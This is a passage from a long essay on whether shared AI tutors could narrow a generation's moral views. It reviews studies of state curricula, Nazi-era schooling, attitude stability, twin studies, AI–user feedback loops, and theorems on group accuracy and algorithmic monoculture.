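Pressure to conform can backfire. After the First World War, some American states banned German from their schools. The economist Vasiliki Fouka found that German-Americans affected by the bans later married within their own group more often and gave their children more distinctively German names. *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2026) surveys models of such oppositional attitudes. A polite chatbot that never attacks a community's beliefs is less likely to provoke this reaction, so it might narrow views more effectively than a hostile government.

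### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province introduced a new high school curriculum that the government said was meant to shape pupils' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and only pupils just starting high school got the new curriculum. Two pupils in the same province who started a year apart could therefore study different politics textbooks.

In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used these differences to measure the textbooks' effects. They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009, and compared neighbouring cohorts within each province with cohorts in provinces that had not switched at the same time. About 94% of the students correctly identified the cover of the textbook their cohort should have used.

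Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. On these subjects, their average views moved by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is a shift of two to four points. The books did not significantly change students' sense of national identity, and views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one the government wanted.

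Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who hold a view because of the new curriculum, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across the survey questions was 8%, though it was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. With all-or-nothing uptake at a rate of 8%, a spread of 20 would fall to 19.2 if the textbook's position matched the cohort's average, but would rise if the textbook was more than about 21 points from that average.

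The students were still at university when they answered, so the results cover the first few years after school. The effect showed no sign of fading in that time, since the older cohorts that had used the new books differed from earlier ones about as much as the youngest did. It was much the same for students on the science track, whose university places hardly depended on the politics exam, so exam pressure alone does not explain it.

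VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, a summary of the research, reports that the new books moved students' belief that China is democratic by about 25% of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Communist Party was associated with a difference of only 10% of a standard deviation. The books' effect on the children of Party members was not significantly different from their effect on other students. A similar shift in both groups would not necessarily narrow the range of views.

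The study is a weak test of narrowing because it measured averages and because pupils already shared a politics curriculum before the reform. It shows the effect of changing the views taught in a shared curriculum, but not the effect of replacing many teachers with one. Students at Peking University are very good at absorbing what they are taught, but they have a reputation for being more liberal and critical of the government than other students, so the effect elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

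Still, the persuasion rate suggests that 0.2 may be too high for the lasting uptake of moral advice. On a typical question, three years of lessons and exams persuaded about one in twelve of the students who could still be persuaded. AI tutors might do better because they answer the child's own questions and children are less likely to suspect a political motive. However, the Chinese students knew who had approved their textbooks, and the books still persuaded some of them.

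### Growing up under the Nazis

A much more extreme case shows how long the effects of schooling can last. From 1933 to 1945, German schools taught racial hatred in almost every subject, and young people had to join the Hitler Youth. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) analysed national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked seven questions about Jews. The sample covered about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, living in 264 towns and cities.

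The researchers counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. One question was whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of the whole sample met this definition, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s. That was more than twice the share among people born in the decade before or after. People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and they answered the surveys at least 50 years later.

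Men born in the 1920s had also gone through Nazi schooling but were no more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical died in the war because they had volunteered for SS units that suffered heavy losses. In places with more anti-Semitic activity before the war's end, fewer men of that age survived to take part in the surveys.

The schools' message had more effect in places where anti-Jewish parties had once been popular. Several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood in German elections between 1890 and 1912, and their support varied greatly between districts. The researchers estimate that for every ten percentage points more of the vote these parties had won in a town, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4.4 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher among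 people born in other decades.

Schooling meant to make a generation uniform therefore increased the differences between places. This pattern resembles the case in which people accept advice only if it fits what they already believe. Local history mattered more than how intensively the regime campaigned. The numbers of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic the 1930s cohort became.

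This study comes closer than the Chinese one to measuring the range of views, because it reports the share of people at one extreme as well as the average. The cohort's average was about 0.35 points higher than other people's on the seven-point scale, but only about one in ten of its members were committed anti-Semites. Because extreme hostility was rarer still among people born later, the cohort was probably more divided on the subject than they were.

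Perhaps nearly all of these children had absorbed the regime's views by 1945 and most of them later gave them up. If so, the surveys recorded how unevenly they gave them up. The children had also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of school. The regime punished dissent, so it was very risky for parents to push back. One former member of the Hitler Youth wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide".

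The damage also outlasted the generation that attended those schools. In towns where the 1930s cohort contained the most extremists, anti-Semitism was higher among people born after 1975, although that schooling had ended in 1945. This held even when the researchers controlled for older voting patterns. An earlier version of the research, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), found evidence that parents had passed such attitudes on to their children.

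### Whether adults keep the views they grew up with

Views formed in childhood matter more if people rarely change them afterwards. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested this with a large American survey that interviewed the same adults three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they have a settled view and their answers fluctuate around it, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does.

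For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If these changes were only fluctuations, about 129 people would have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

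Kiley and Vaisey repeated this for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. About 40% of them showed no sign of lasting change. For most of the 183, fewer than 1% of people appeared to have changed permanently, and the figure never exceeded 5%. Where age made a difference, lasting change was usually more common among people under about 30. Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) used a different method and also found that settled views explained the answers better in most cases (71% of 536), while lasting change did so in 16%. Gun ownership was one of the few items that clearly showed lasting change, and people tend to keep a gun once they have bought it.

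But four years is a short time, and small changes can add up. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) examined 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries. He concludes that early experience has a strong and lasting influence but that adults still change, usually by small amounts. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers reached opposite conclusions because they asked whether people change instead of how much. The two sides are not very far apart on how much people change.

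If moral views mostly settle by early adulthood, later experience would do little to restore a range of views that AI tutors had narrowed. The same evidence suggests that much of the change chatbots produce in adults' opinions in experiments would wear off. But the American survey covers only people 18 and older, so it can't show whether parents, schools, friends or temperament produced the views people already hold by that age.

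Kiley and Vaisey's method would also miss the change that matters most here, a whole population growing more alike in adulthood. If everyone moved a fifth of the way towards the average, the most permissive person would still be the most permissive and the strictest still the strictest. The researchers point out that their measure of lasting change does not register this kind of shift, so the population's views could still appear settled.

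### When the family's influence fades

Twin studies give a rough idea of when upbringing matters most. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose the correlation between twins' political views is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives 0.4, the share of the variation that researchers attribute to genes. Subtracting this from 0.6 leaves 0.2 for shared upbringing. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

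*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. Among children and teenagers, differences in political attitudes came from the environment, and the environment that twins shared grew more important through adolescence. Among people in their early twenties who had left home, genes began to explain a sizeable share of the differences. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* gives about 40% as the usual estimate of the genetic share. These estimates assume that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, an assumption that critics of the method doubt.

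A family's influence could therefore weaken just as its children start to choose their own friends, news and neighbourhoods. An AI tutor's influence might weaken at the same age, and the values of people with different temperaments would then diverge again. But they may keep using the tutor after they leave home, since ChatGPT is as available in a student flat as in the family home.

Twin studies could not detect an influence that reaches every child equally, because they only explain differences between people. A tutor that moved every child's view by the same amount would create no such differences. The German surveys detected this kind of influence because they compared people born at different times. A family's influence could therefore fade at 20 while a cohort's shared experience lasts a lifetime.

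If a common tutor narrowed the differences between families, genes might appear to become more important. Suppose genes account for 160 of 400 points of variance, or 40%. If the tutor removed 100 points of variance from upbringing and other experiences, the same genetic differences would account for 160 of 300 points, or 53%.

### Whether earlier generations held a wider range of views

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, although television, mass schooling and the internet might have been expected to make them more alike. They used surveys of about 406,000 people in 76 countries. Values diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, became more similar.

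This is good evidence that shared technology does not automatically produce shared values. It doesn't settle the question about AI tutors, partly because television carried very different programmes in Texas and Pakistan, whereas children in both places can ask the same model about their friends. The study also compares national averages, so it doesn't show whether people within each country became more alike.

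Paul DiMaggio, John Evans and Bethany Bryson found in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (1996) that the spread of Americans' answers had not grown on most issues from the 1970s to the 1990s, with abortion the main exception. Americans had come closer together on race and the role of women. As an example of growing agreement, Kiley and Vaisey note that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, but three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. If support fell to 10%, the entropy of the answers would have fallen from 0.97 to 0.47.

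How varied a generation's views look also depends on when researchers measure them. According to Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to about half around 2011 and about 70% by 2021. Entropy rose from 0.84 to 1 and then fell to 0.88, although opinion moved in the same direction throughout. A researcher could therefore have found that views were becoming more varied or less varied, depending on which years they compared.

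These figures cover adults of all ages, but a fair comparison between generations needs answers from people of the same age. Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high school seniors since 1975, could provide them for some values. Researchers have mostly used such surveys to compare averages rather than how widely views vary, so the historical baseline for judging the effect of AI tutors is still largely missing. If today's 17-year-olds turned out to agree more than earlier ones did, researchers would also need to compare heavy and light users of AI, because views could have converged for many other reasons.

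### Models that learn from the people they have taught

Unlike textbooks, AI models learn from their readers. Children taught by today's models will write some of the text that trains the models their own children use. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. It lists the connection between short experiments and long-term change as an open question.

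*The Lock-in Hypothesis* contains the most developed theory of this feedback. In its model, many people estimate an unknown quantity, and each regularly makes a new but imperfect observation. An AI system learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which people use to update their own. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence more than once.

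Whether this does lasting harm depends on the number of users and on trust. Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives the AI's. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer.

If an AI gives each of its 100 users' confidence a weight of 0.2, it collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units for every unit that each user has. If each user gives the AI's confidence the same weight, each then takes back 0.2 × 20 = 4 units. Confidence quadruples each time this happens, while new observations add only a fixed amount, so errors in the first few observations become permanent. If both weights are 0.05, each user takes back only a quarter of a unit, and new observations eventually correct the errors.

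With millions of users, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold. But the weights would probably shrink as the number of users grew, because each person can have only a small influence on an AI system that learns from millions. The paper makes a similar point about people, who may learn less from a poll of five million strangers than from a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out conversations between people and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. One such source is providers' written rules for their AI systems, which don't change just because users' opinions do.

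The model applies awkwardly to morals because it assumes that there is a correct answer and that people keep receiving new evidence about it. Someone who sees a lie hurt a friend arguably receives such evidence. If there are no correct moral answers, the group can't become certain of a false one, but it could still become certain of a single answer just because that answer was popular early on.

The paper's simulations use conversations instead of the equations. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with different opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. After 200 rounds on each of four topics, the opinions had gathered near one end of the scale or the other. So people who repeatedly exchange views with a system that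 summarises everyone's opinions need not reach a compromise.

These results may reflect the language model more than they reflect people. All the simulated people were copies of one program, with instructions about how far to trust the authority, and copies of a program that is easily swayed would converge on any topic. The simulated people had no parents, religion or experiences that might have given them a reason to resist.

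The paper's third piece of evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that real users had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. After removing repetitive messages, the researchers measured the variety of ideas related to morality, politics or religion. Variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the paper's main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three updates to the models, as one would expect if models that had learned from more recent users made people's ideas more alike.

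The researchers looked at the most active 1% of users to check whether the decline came only from different people joining the site. All six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The ideas in people's messages are also a poor guide to their opinions. If thousands of people ask about the same election, their messages become more alike even if they plan to vote for different candidates. A year of updates is also a very short time compared with a generation.

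The example of parents and children gives a rough sense of how shared AI advice could affect the spread of views over several generations. In that example, inheritance from two parents and a steady supply of individual differences kept the spread at 20. Suppose that every generation also takes advice from a shared AI model that has learned the average view of the people it advises. The table shows the spread for lasting uptakes of 0.1 and 0.2.

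| Generation | Lasting uptake of 0.1 | Lasting uptake of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| First | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Second | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Long run | 14.4 | 11.1 |

The narrowing continues after the first generation because children start from the views of parents who have already become more alike. It eventually stops because every child still brings new differences. The total narrowing would be smaller if parents resisted it, and larger if children who asked an AI system about everything had fewer of the odd friendships, books and accidents that create these differences.

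## Why people who judge independently can do better as a group

Even if AI tutors narrowed a cohort's range of moral views, this would matter only if the lost variety had been useful. Several results in mathematics and philosophy suggest that variety is often useful, because a group can be more accurate than its members as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. These results apply only if some answers are better than others, which is easier to accept about guilt in a murder trial than about moral questions. If no answer were better than any other, a group couldn't lose accuracy by thinking alike.

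### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the best answer to the earlier question of how strong a duty people have to help strangers abroad is 60, and three people answer 20, 40 and 90. Their answers are off by 40, 20 and 30 points, but their average, 50, is off by only 10. Two of the answers are too low and one is too high, so the errors partly cancel.

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a general rule that holds for any set of numbers:

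group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the views

An answer's squared error is the square of its distance from the best answer, and the group's answer is the average of its members' answers. In the example, the members' average squared error is 967 and the variance of their answers is 867. The group's squared error is the difference, 100.

Now suppose an AI tutor brings all three people to 45. Each is now off by 15 points, less than any of them was before, and the average individual squared error falls from 967 to 225. But the variance is now zero, so the group's squared error is also 225, more than twice what it was. Testing the three people separately would show that each had improved but would miss the increase in the group's error.

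The rule does not prove that variety makes groups accurate. If the tutor had brought everyone to 50, the variety would have disappeared, but the group's squared error would still be 100. The harm came from moving the average from 50 to 45, further from the best answer. Adding two people who answer 0 and 100 would greatly increase the variance without improving the average. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) draws the same distinction: a crowd benefits from errors that are only weakly correlated, which is different from having widely spread answers.

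The damage is also much smaller when people move only part of the way toward the advice. With an uptake of 0.2 and advice at 45, the average falls to 49 and the group's squared error rises from 100 to 121. If the tutor erred on the other side and advised 75, the average would rise to 55 and the squared error would fall to 25, even though the tutor's answer is worse than the group's original average. A shared adviser does most harm when it repeats mistakes that people already make, and language models probably repeat many of these because they learn from what people write.

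People don't necessarily become more accurate as their views converge, though discussion can still help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made people's estimates more alike but no more accurate.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) report that averaging the answers that small groups reach through discussion works better than averaging the answers of people who never talked. When they repeated the procedure with AI models, discussion improved the answers of groups of different models, but not when every model in the group was a copy of the same one. Classmates who all learned from the same tutor might likewise learn less from each other.

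### Many votes from one source

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote is right. If five people judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, because at least three of them have to be wrong for the majority to be wrong. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. But if people are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong.

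If a million people all follow one source that is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right 80% of the time, which makes them less reliable than the five.

Most real groups lie somewhere in between. Suppose some members of a very large group follow the same AI system and the rest judge for themselves, and that the AI and each independent person are right 80% of the time. When the AI is wrong, only the independent people can be right. If 30% of the group follow the AI, 56% of the group (80% of the remaining 70%) are still right, so the majority is right. If 40% follow it, only 48% are right, so the majority is wrong. The majority's accuracy drops from nearly 100% to 80% once more than 37.5% of the group follow the AI. If independent people are right only 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%.

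Children still seek little advice from AI, so by this reckoning a cohort might lose little accuracy for years as AI use grows, and then lose a lot quickly. Real thresholds would be less sharp, because people differ in ability and some questions are harder than others.

#### When everyone has the same evidence

People can reason independently and still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. The hair could mislead every juror, even if each one thinks carefully and alone.

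Condorcet's theorem requires that, once we know whether the defendant is guilty, we can learn nothing more about one juror's vote from another's. This condition fails when jurors share the same evidence. If we know that the defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors vote to acquit, we can infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh will probably acquit too. Dietrich and List proved that, as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. They assume only that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would.

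Suppose the defendant was as likely to be guilty as innocent before the trial, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time. Even if ten million jurors all vote to convict, we should be only 90% sure the defendant is guilty. A court that requires 95% certainty could never convict, however many jurors it added.

Dietrich and List contrast their model with earlier ones in which jurors follow opinion leaders or belong to schools of thought. In those earlier models, the probability of a correct majority verdict still approaches certainty as the jury grows, but more slowly, provided the votes are not too highly correlated.

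AI tutors could create both kinds of dependence. A girl who asks ChatGPT whether to forgive a friend and accepts its answer is following an opinion leader. If she asks for the considerations on each side and weighs them herself, she is more like a juror who shares evidence with the other jurors, because other children are weighing much the same list. The narrow range of reasons that models give is therefore a problem even for children who make up their own minds, since careful thought can't restore a consideration that nobody has mentioned. But children also have evidence of their own, such as the look on a friend's face after a lie, so shared evidence limits them less than it limits a jury.

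#### How many judges a group really has

A simple formula shows how much correlated errors cost. Let *r* be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of *n* such people is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys. With *r* = 0.1, a million judges count as about ten, and so do a billion, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*.

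In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On the main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

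Models from different companies made almost as many of the same errors as models from one company. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) had similarly found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. Human panels did better in Kohli's study, where they were equivalent to four to six independent judges. But sentence logic is very different from morals, where treating the majority view as correct would make every dissenter wrong by definition.

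The formula applies to averages and can mislead when a group votes. In the example of the AI and its followers, the errors have a correlation of 0.09 if 30% of the group follow the AI and 0.16 if 40% do. By the formula, the group is equivalent to about eleven independent judges in the first case and about six in the second. But its majority is almost always right in the first case and right only 80% of the time in the second, which is less often than a majority of five independent people.

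### What agreement is worth as evidence

Members of a group also have to decide how much to trust it, and people often take agreement as a sign that a view is correct. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He argued that their agreement should not make anyone more confident in the guru's view.

Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true, and you learn that somebody who is right 80% of the time believes it. The odds that it is true are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable person reached the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second person just repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the second person's belief adds no information even though it is just as likely to be right.

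By Goldman's test, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first person is right than when he is wrong. Someone who accepts 40% of a guru's true claims and 40% of his false ones adds none, even though she rejects most of what he says. A follower who listens critically might accept 90% of his true claims and only half of his false ones. Her agreement would then raise the odds that a claim is true from 4 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

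Children who question an AI tutor's advice could remain partly independent of it. The adults in the experiments by Landes and colleagues questioned advice only to a limited extent, rejecting absurd reasons but not requiring good ones. Listeners like these would filter out the worst mistakes but still pass on plausible ones.

The followers of an AI system are also harder to recognise than those of a guru. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence because many people consult one authoritative source in private. A boy who hears from four classmates that he was wrong to report a cheat may think he has four independent opinions, but if three of them asked ChatGPT, he has closer to two.

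In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady replied to Goldman that opinions which depend on one another can still count separately. This seems right in some cases. If people choose their guru carefully, the size of his following is evidence that he is reliable. But children mostly choose a chatbot because it is popular or good at homework, so its popularity is little evidence of good moral judgment.

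### Finding answers nobody has yet

Averages and votes combine answers that people already have. Variety may matter more when somebody has to think of a better one.

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, each person improves a solution step by step until they see no further improvement, then hands it to the next person. If the best reasoner always gets stuck at a solution worth 90 out of 100, ten copies of that reasoner will get stuck there too. Someone who usually reaches only 70 alone might notice the flaw that the best reasoner misses and so take the group to 100.

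Hong and Page proved that a large enough group chosen at random will beat an equally large group of the best individuals if certain assumptions hold. They assumed that nobody can always find the best solution alone, that somebody in the population can improve any imperfect solution, and that the population is large enough to contain many copies of each type of person. The group of the best individuals then consists of copies of the single best one.

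The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the Hong-Page theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If somebody can always improve an imperfect solution, a group that includes everybody will obviously reach the best one, and copies of one imperfect person won't. Page defended the theorem, but *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson's objection and presents a theorem in the same style with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity.

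Thompson's objection is a good reason not to cite the theorem as proof that diverse groups reason better. The theorem does show how a group of excellent reasoners can fail if they are all excellent in the same way. Its assumption about copies is far-fetched for a committee of experts, but less so for children who all ask the same AI model. However, the theorem also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement as soon as somebody suggests it, which has rarely been true of moral progress.

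#### Settling too early

A group can also give up on a good idea too soon. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman discussed research on stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any, and most of the field dropped the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium was a major cause.

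In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two treatments. Each tests whichever treatment looks better so far and learns from colleagues' results. If everyone sees everyone's results, a few unlucky trials can lead them all to abandon the better treatment. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections take longer to agree but are right more often, because some members are still testing the better treatment when the bad luck ends. Members who hold firmly to their first opinions can have the same effect. A group that combines few connections with very stubborn members may never agree.

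This result is less general than it first appeared. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that fewer connections helped mainly when the problem was hard, for instance because the treatments were almost equally good or each scientist had little data. When evidence is plentiful, sharing it is better. Moral questions are probably hard too, since people learn slowly and uncertainly how well a moral idea works in practice.

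### Testing the case against monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan based their case against shared algorithms on a model in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one from an algorithm that both can buy. The firms hire in random order, and the second picks from whoever is left.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranks second. If the second firm uses its own ranking, it may get that ranking's first choice. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either is usually better than the runner-up, so a second opinion is useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough for both firms to prefer it but not accurate enough to make up for losing the second opinion.

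The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower than if both firms had used their own judgment. In another, with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than people. It also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under one standard model of those mistakes, sharing makes no difference, and in some cases a firm is better off using its competitor's ranking.

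Hiring is a poor match for moral advice in one respect, since two firms can't hire the same person but any number of people can hold the same view. The model fits better when people divide up moral work. If every young campaigner asked the same AI which injustice most needs attention, they might all choose the same one, or work down the same list and miss a problem the AI had ranked too low.

#### The defence of monoculture

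Raghavan later published a defence of monoculture with Brian Hedden, in April 2026. They accept that many independent algorithms beat a single algorithm of the same quality, but raise three objections to using this as an argument against monoculture in practice.

One objection is that people's judgments aren't independent either. Hiring managers, for example, share a tendency to overrate attractive candidates. This applies strongly to moral judgments. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and asking more Americans would not have corrected that error.

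They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates the shared algorithm misses. This argument is much less persuasive for moral views, because a teenager gains nothing by having an unusual opinion about forgiveness and may lose friends over it.

Their most interesting objection is that a single algorithm could combine the judgments of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all their separate estimates made the best hires. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. An AI tutor that gave every child the average of humanity's considered views might work the same way. In the example of the three people, it would bring everyone to 50, so the group would do no worse and each person's error would fall to 10 points.

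Today's models fall short of this because they under-represent minority verdicts and less common reasons. A deeper problem is that a tutor that learned from its own former pupils would partly be averaging views they had taken from it, whereas the firms in the simulations always have fresh estimates to pool. A pooled adviser works best if many people keep forming their own opinions without it.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it leads to too little exploration. They proved a result similar to Zollman's. In their model, people choose repeatedly between two options, always taking the one with the better record. Over a long enough period, society is more likely to misidentify the better option if everyone shares one record than if separate groups keep their own.

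For example, suppose an unlucky start leads any group to give up on the better option 20% of the time. If everyone shares one record, everyone gives up on it that often, but if five groups keep separate records and their luck is unrelated, all five give up on it only about 3 times in 10,000. Hedden and Raghavan say this is less of a problem in hiring, because firms can't all take the same person and so have to try others. Nothing similar forces people to try different moral views, so the result applies more directly to an AI tutor than to a hiring algorithm.

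Hedden and Raghavan point to research showing that a group can explore enough without complete separation if its members want sufficiently different things, or if a small share of them enjoy taking risks or ignore the recommendations. A few communities that rarely consulted AI could preserve options for everyone else, if other people noticed when those options turned out well.

### A simulation of shared advice

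A simulation from August 2026 comes closest to the case of a cohort with a shared tutor, although it is about scientists. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, modelled communities of 100 researchers. Each researcher's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and how well one decision works depends on several of the others.

In each round, a researcher may copy a more successful colleague, ask an AI system or change one decision on their own. They keep a change only if it improves their results. The AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. In the basic version, it tells everyone to copy those ten from whoever is doing best. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

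This uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. Low or moderate use of the AI still improved the community's final results when the AI's ten decisions had little to do with the other ten. When the two halves were closely connected, the AI helped very little at best, and heavy use made results worse.

The advice produced quick gains in both low-skilled and high-skilled communities. Researchers who could work on only five decisions on their own kept a small part of the gain. Those who could work on 15 often ended up worse off than they would have been without the AI, because everyone settled on a fairly good strategy before anyone had found a better one. So an early evaluation of an AI tutor could show real benefits and miss a later loss.

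A moral outlook is probably closer to the connected kind of problem. Advice to cut off people who treat you badly may suit a student in a large city who can easily make new friends. The same advice could be disastrous in a village where everyone depends on their relatives, and the village may have customs of apology that make cutting people off unnecessary. An adviser that recommends whatever works for the most successful person overlooks such connections.

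Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Recommending a strategy at random from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the problem was separable. Advice that took account of each researcher's other decisions worked much better, improving results across a wide range of problems. When people used it sparingly, it also preserved or slightly increased variety. This kind of personalisation differs from sycophancy because it fits advice to a person's circumstances without telling them they are right.

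The personalised AI in the simulation knew every researcher's full strategy and the exact result of each change it considered, which no real AI does. The simulated researchers could also tell at once whether advice had helped, whereas people who follow bad moral advice may not find out for years, if ever. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that bad advice would have worse consequences in reality, and that their model leaves out the risk that personalisation will strengthen people's biases.

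### When a better common teacher outweighs lost variety

A shared teacher improves a group's average answer if its advice is more accurate than that average. This is harder than being more accurate than each member, and how much harder depends on how much people's errors already have in common. The table assumes a million people whose answers are each typically 20 points from the best answer.

| Correlation between people's errors | Independent judges they count as | Typical error of their average |
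|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 points |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 2 points |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 6.3 points |
| 0.3 | about 3.3 | 11 points |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 14.1 points |

Suppose an AI tutor is typically off by 10 points, half the error of a typical person. If everyone adopted its answers, the group's average would improve only in the last two rows. A shared tutor may therefore help a lot, with little risk, when members of a cohort already share most of their prejudices. If their mistakes are mostly individual, the group would do better if they kept their own judgments.

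The test is much easier to pass if people take only some of the tutor's advice. With an uptake of 0.2, a tutor whose errors are unrelated to the group's improves the average as long as its typical error is less than three times the group's. In the row for a correlation of 0.1, that limit is about 19 points, so even a tutor hardly better than a typical person would help. If the tutor makes the same mistakes as the group, it again has to be more accurate than the group to help. For example, a model trained only on what Americans wrote in 1958 would probably have reproduced their disapproval of interracial marriage.

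These calculations cover a single question that everyone answers once. A common teacher is most useful when the better answer is already known but many people haven't heard it, as when a child grows up believing that epilepsy is a punishment for sin. It is riskier when the best answer may be one that only a few people hold or that nobody has thought of. A tutor could be more accurate than the group on every question people ask today and still leave them with fewer ideas for the questions they face later.

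## What reflection on long-term values needs from the people who do it

One of those later questions is what humanity should do with its long-term future. Some philosophers think people should put off answering it until they are safe from extinction. That would leave the answer to a generation that grew up with AI tutors, or to its descendants.

### Survival first, values later

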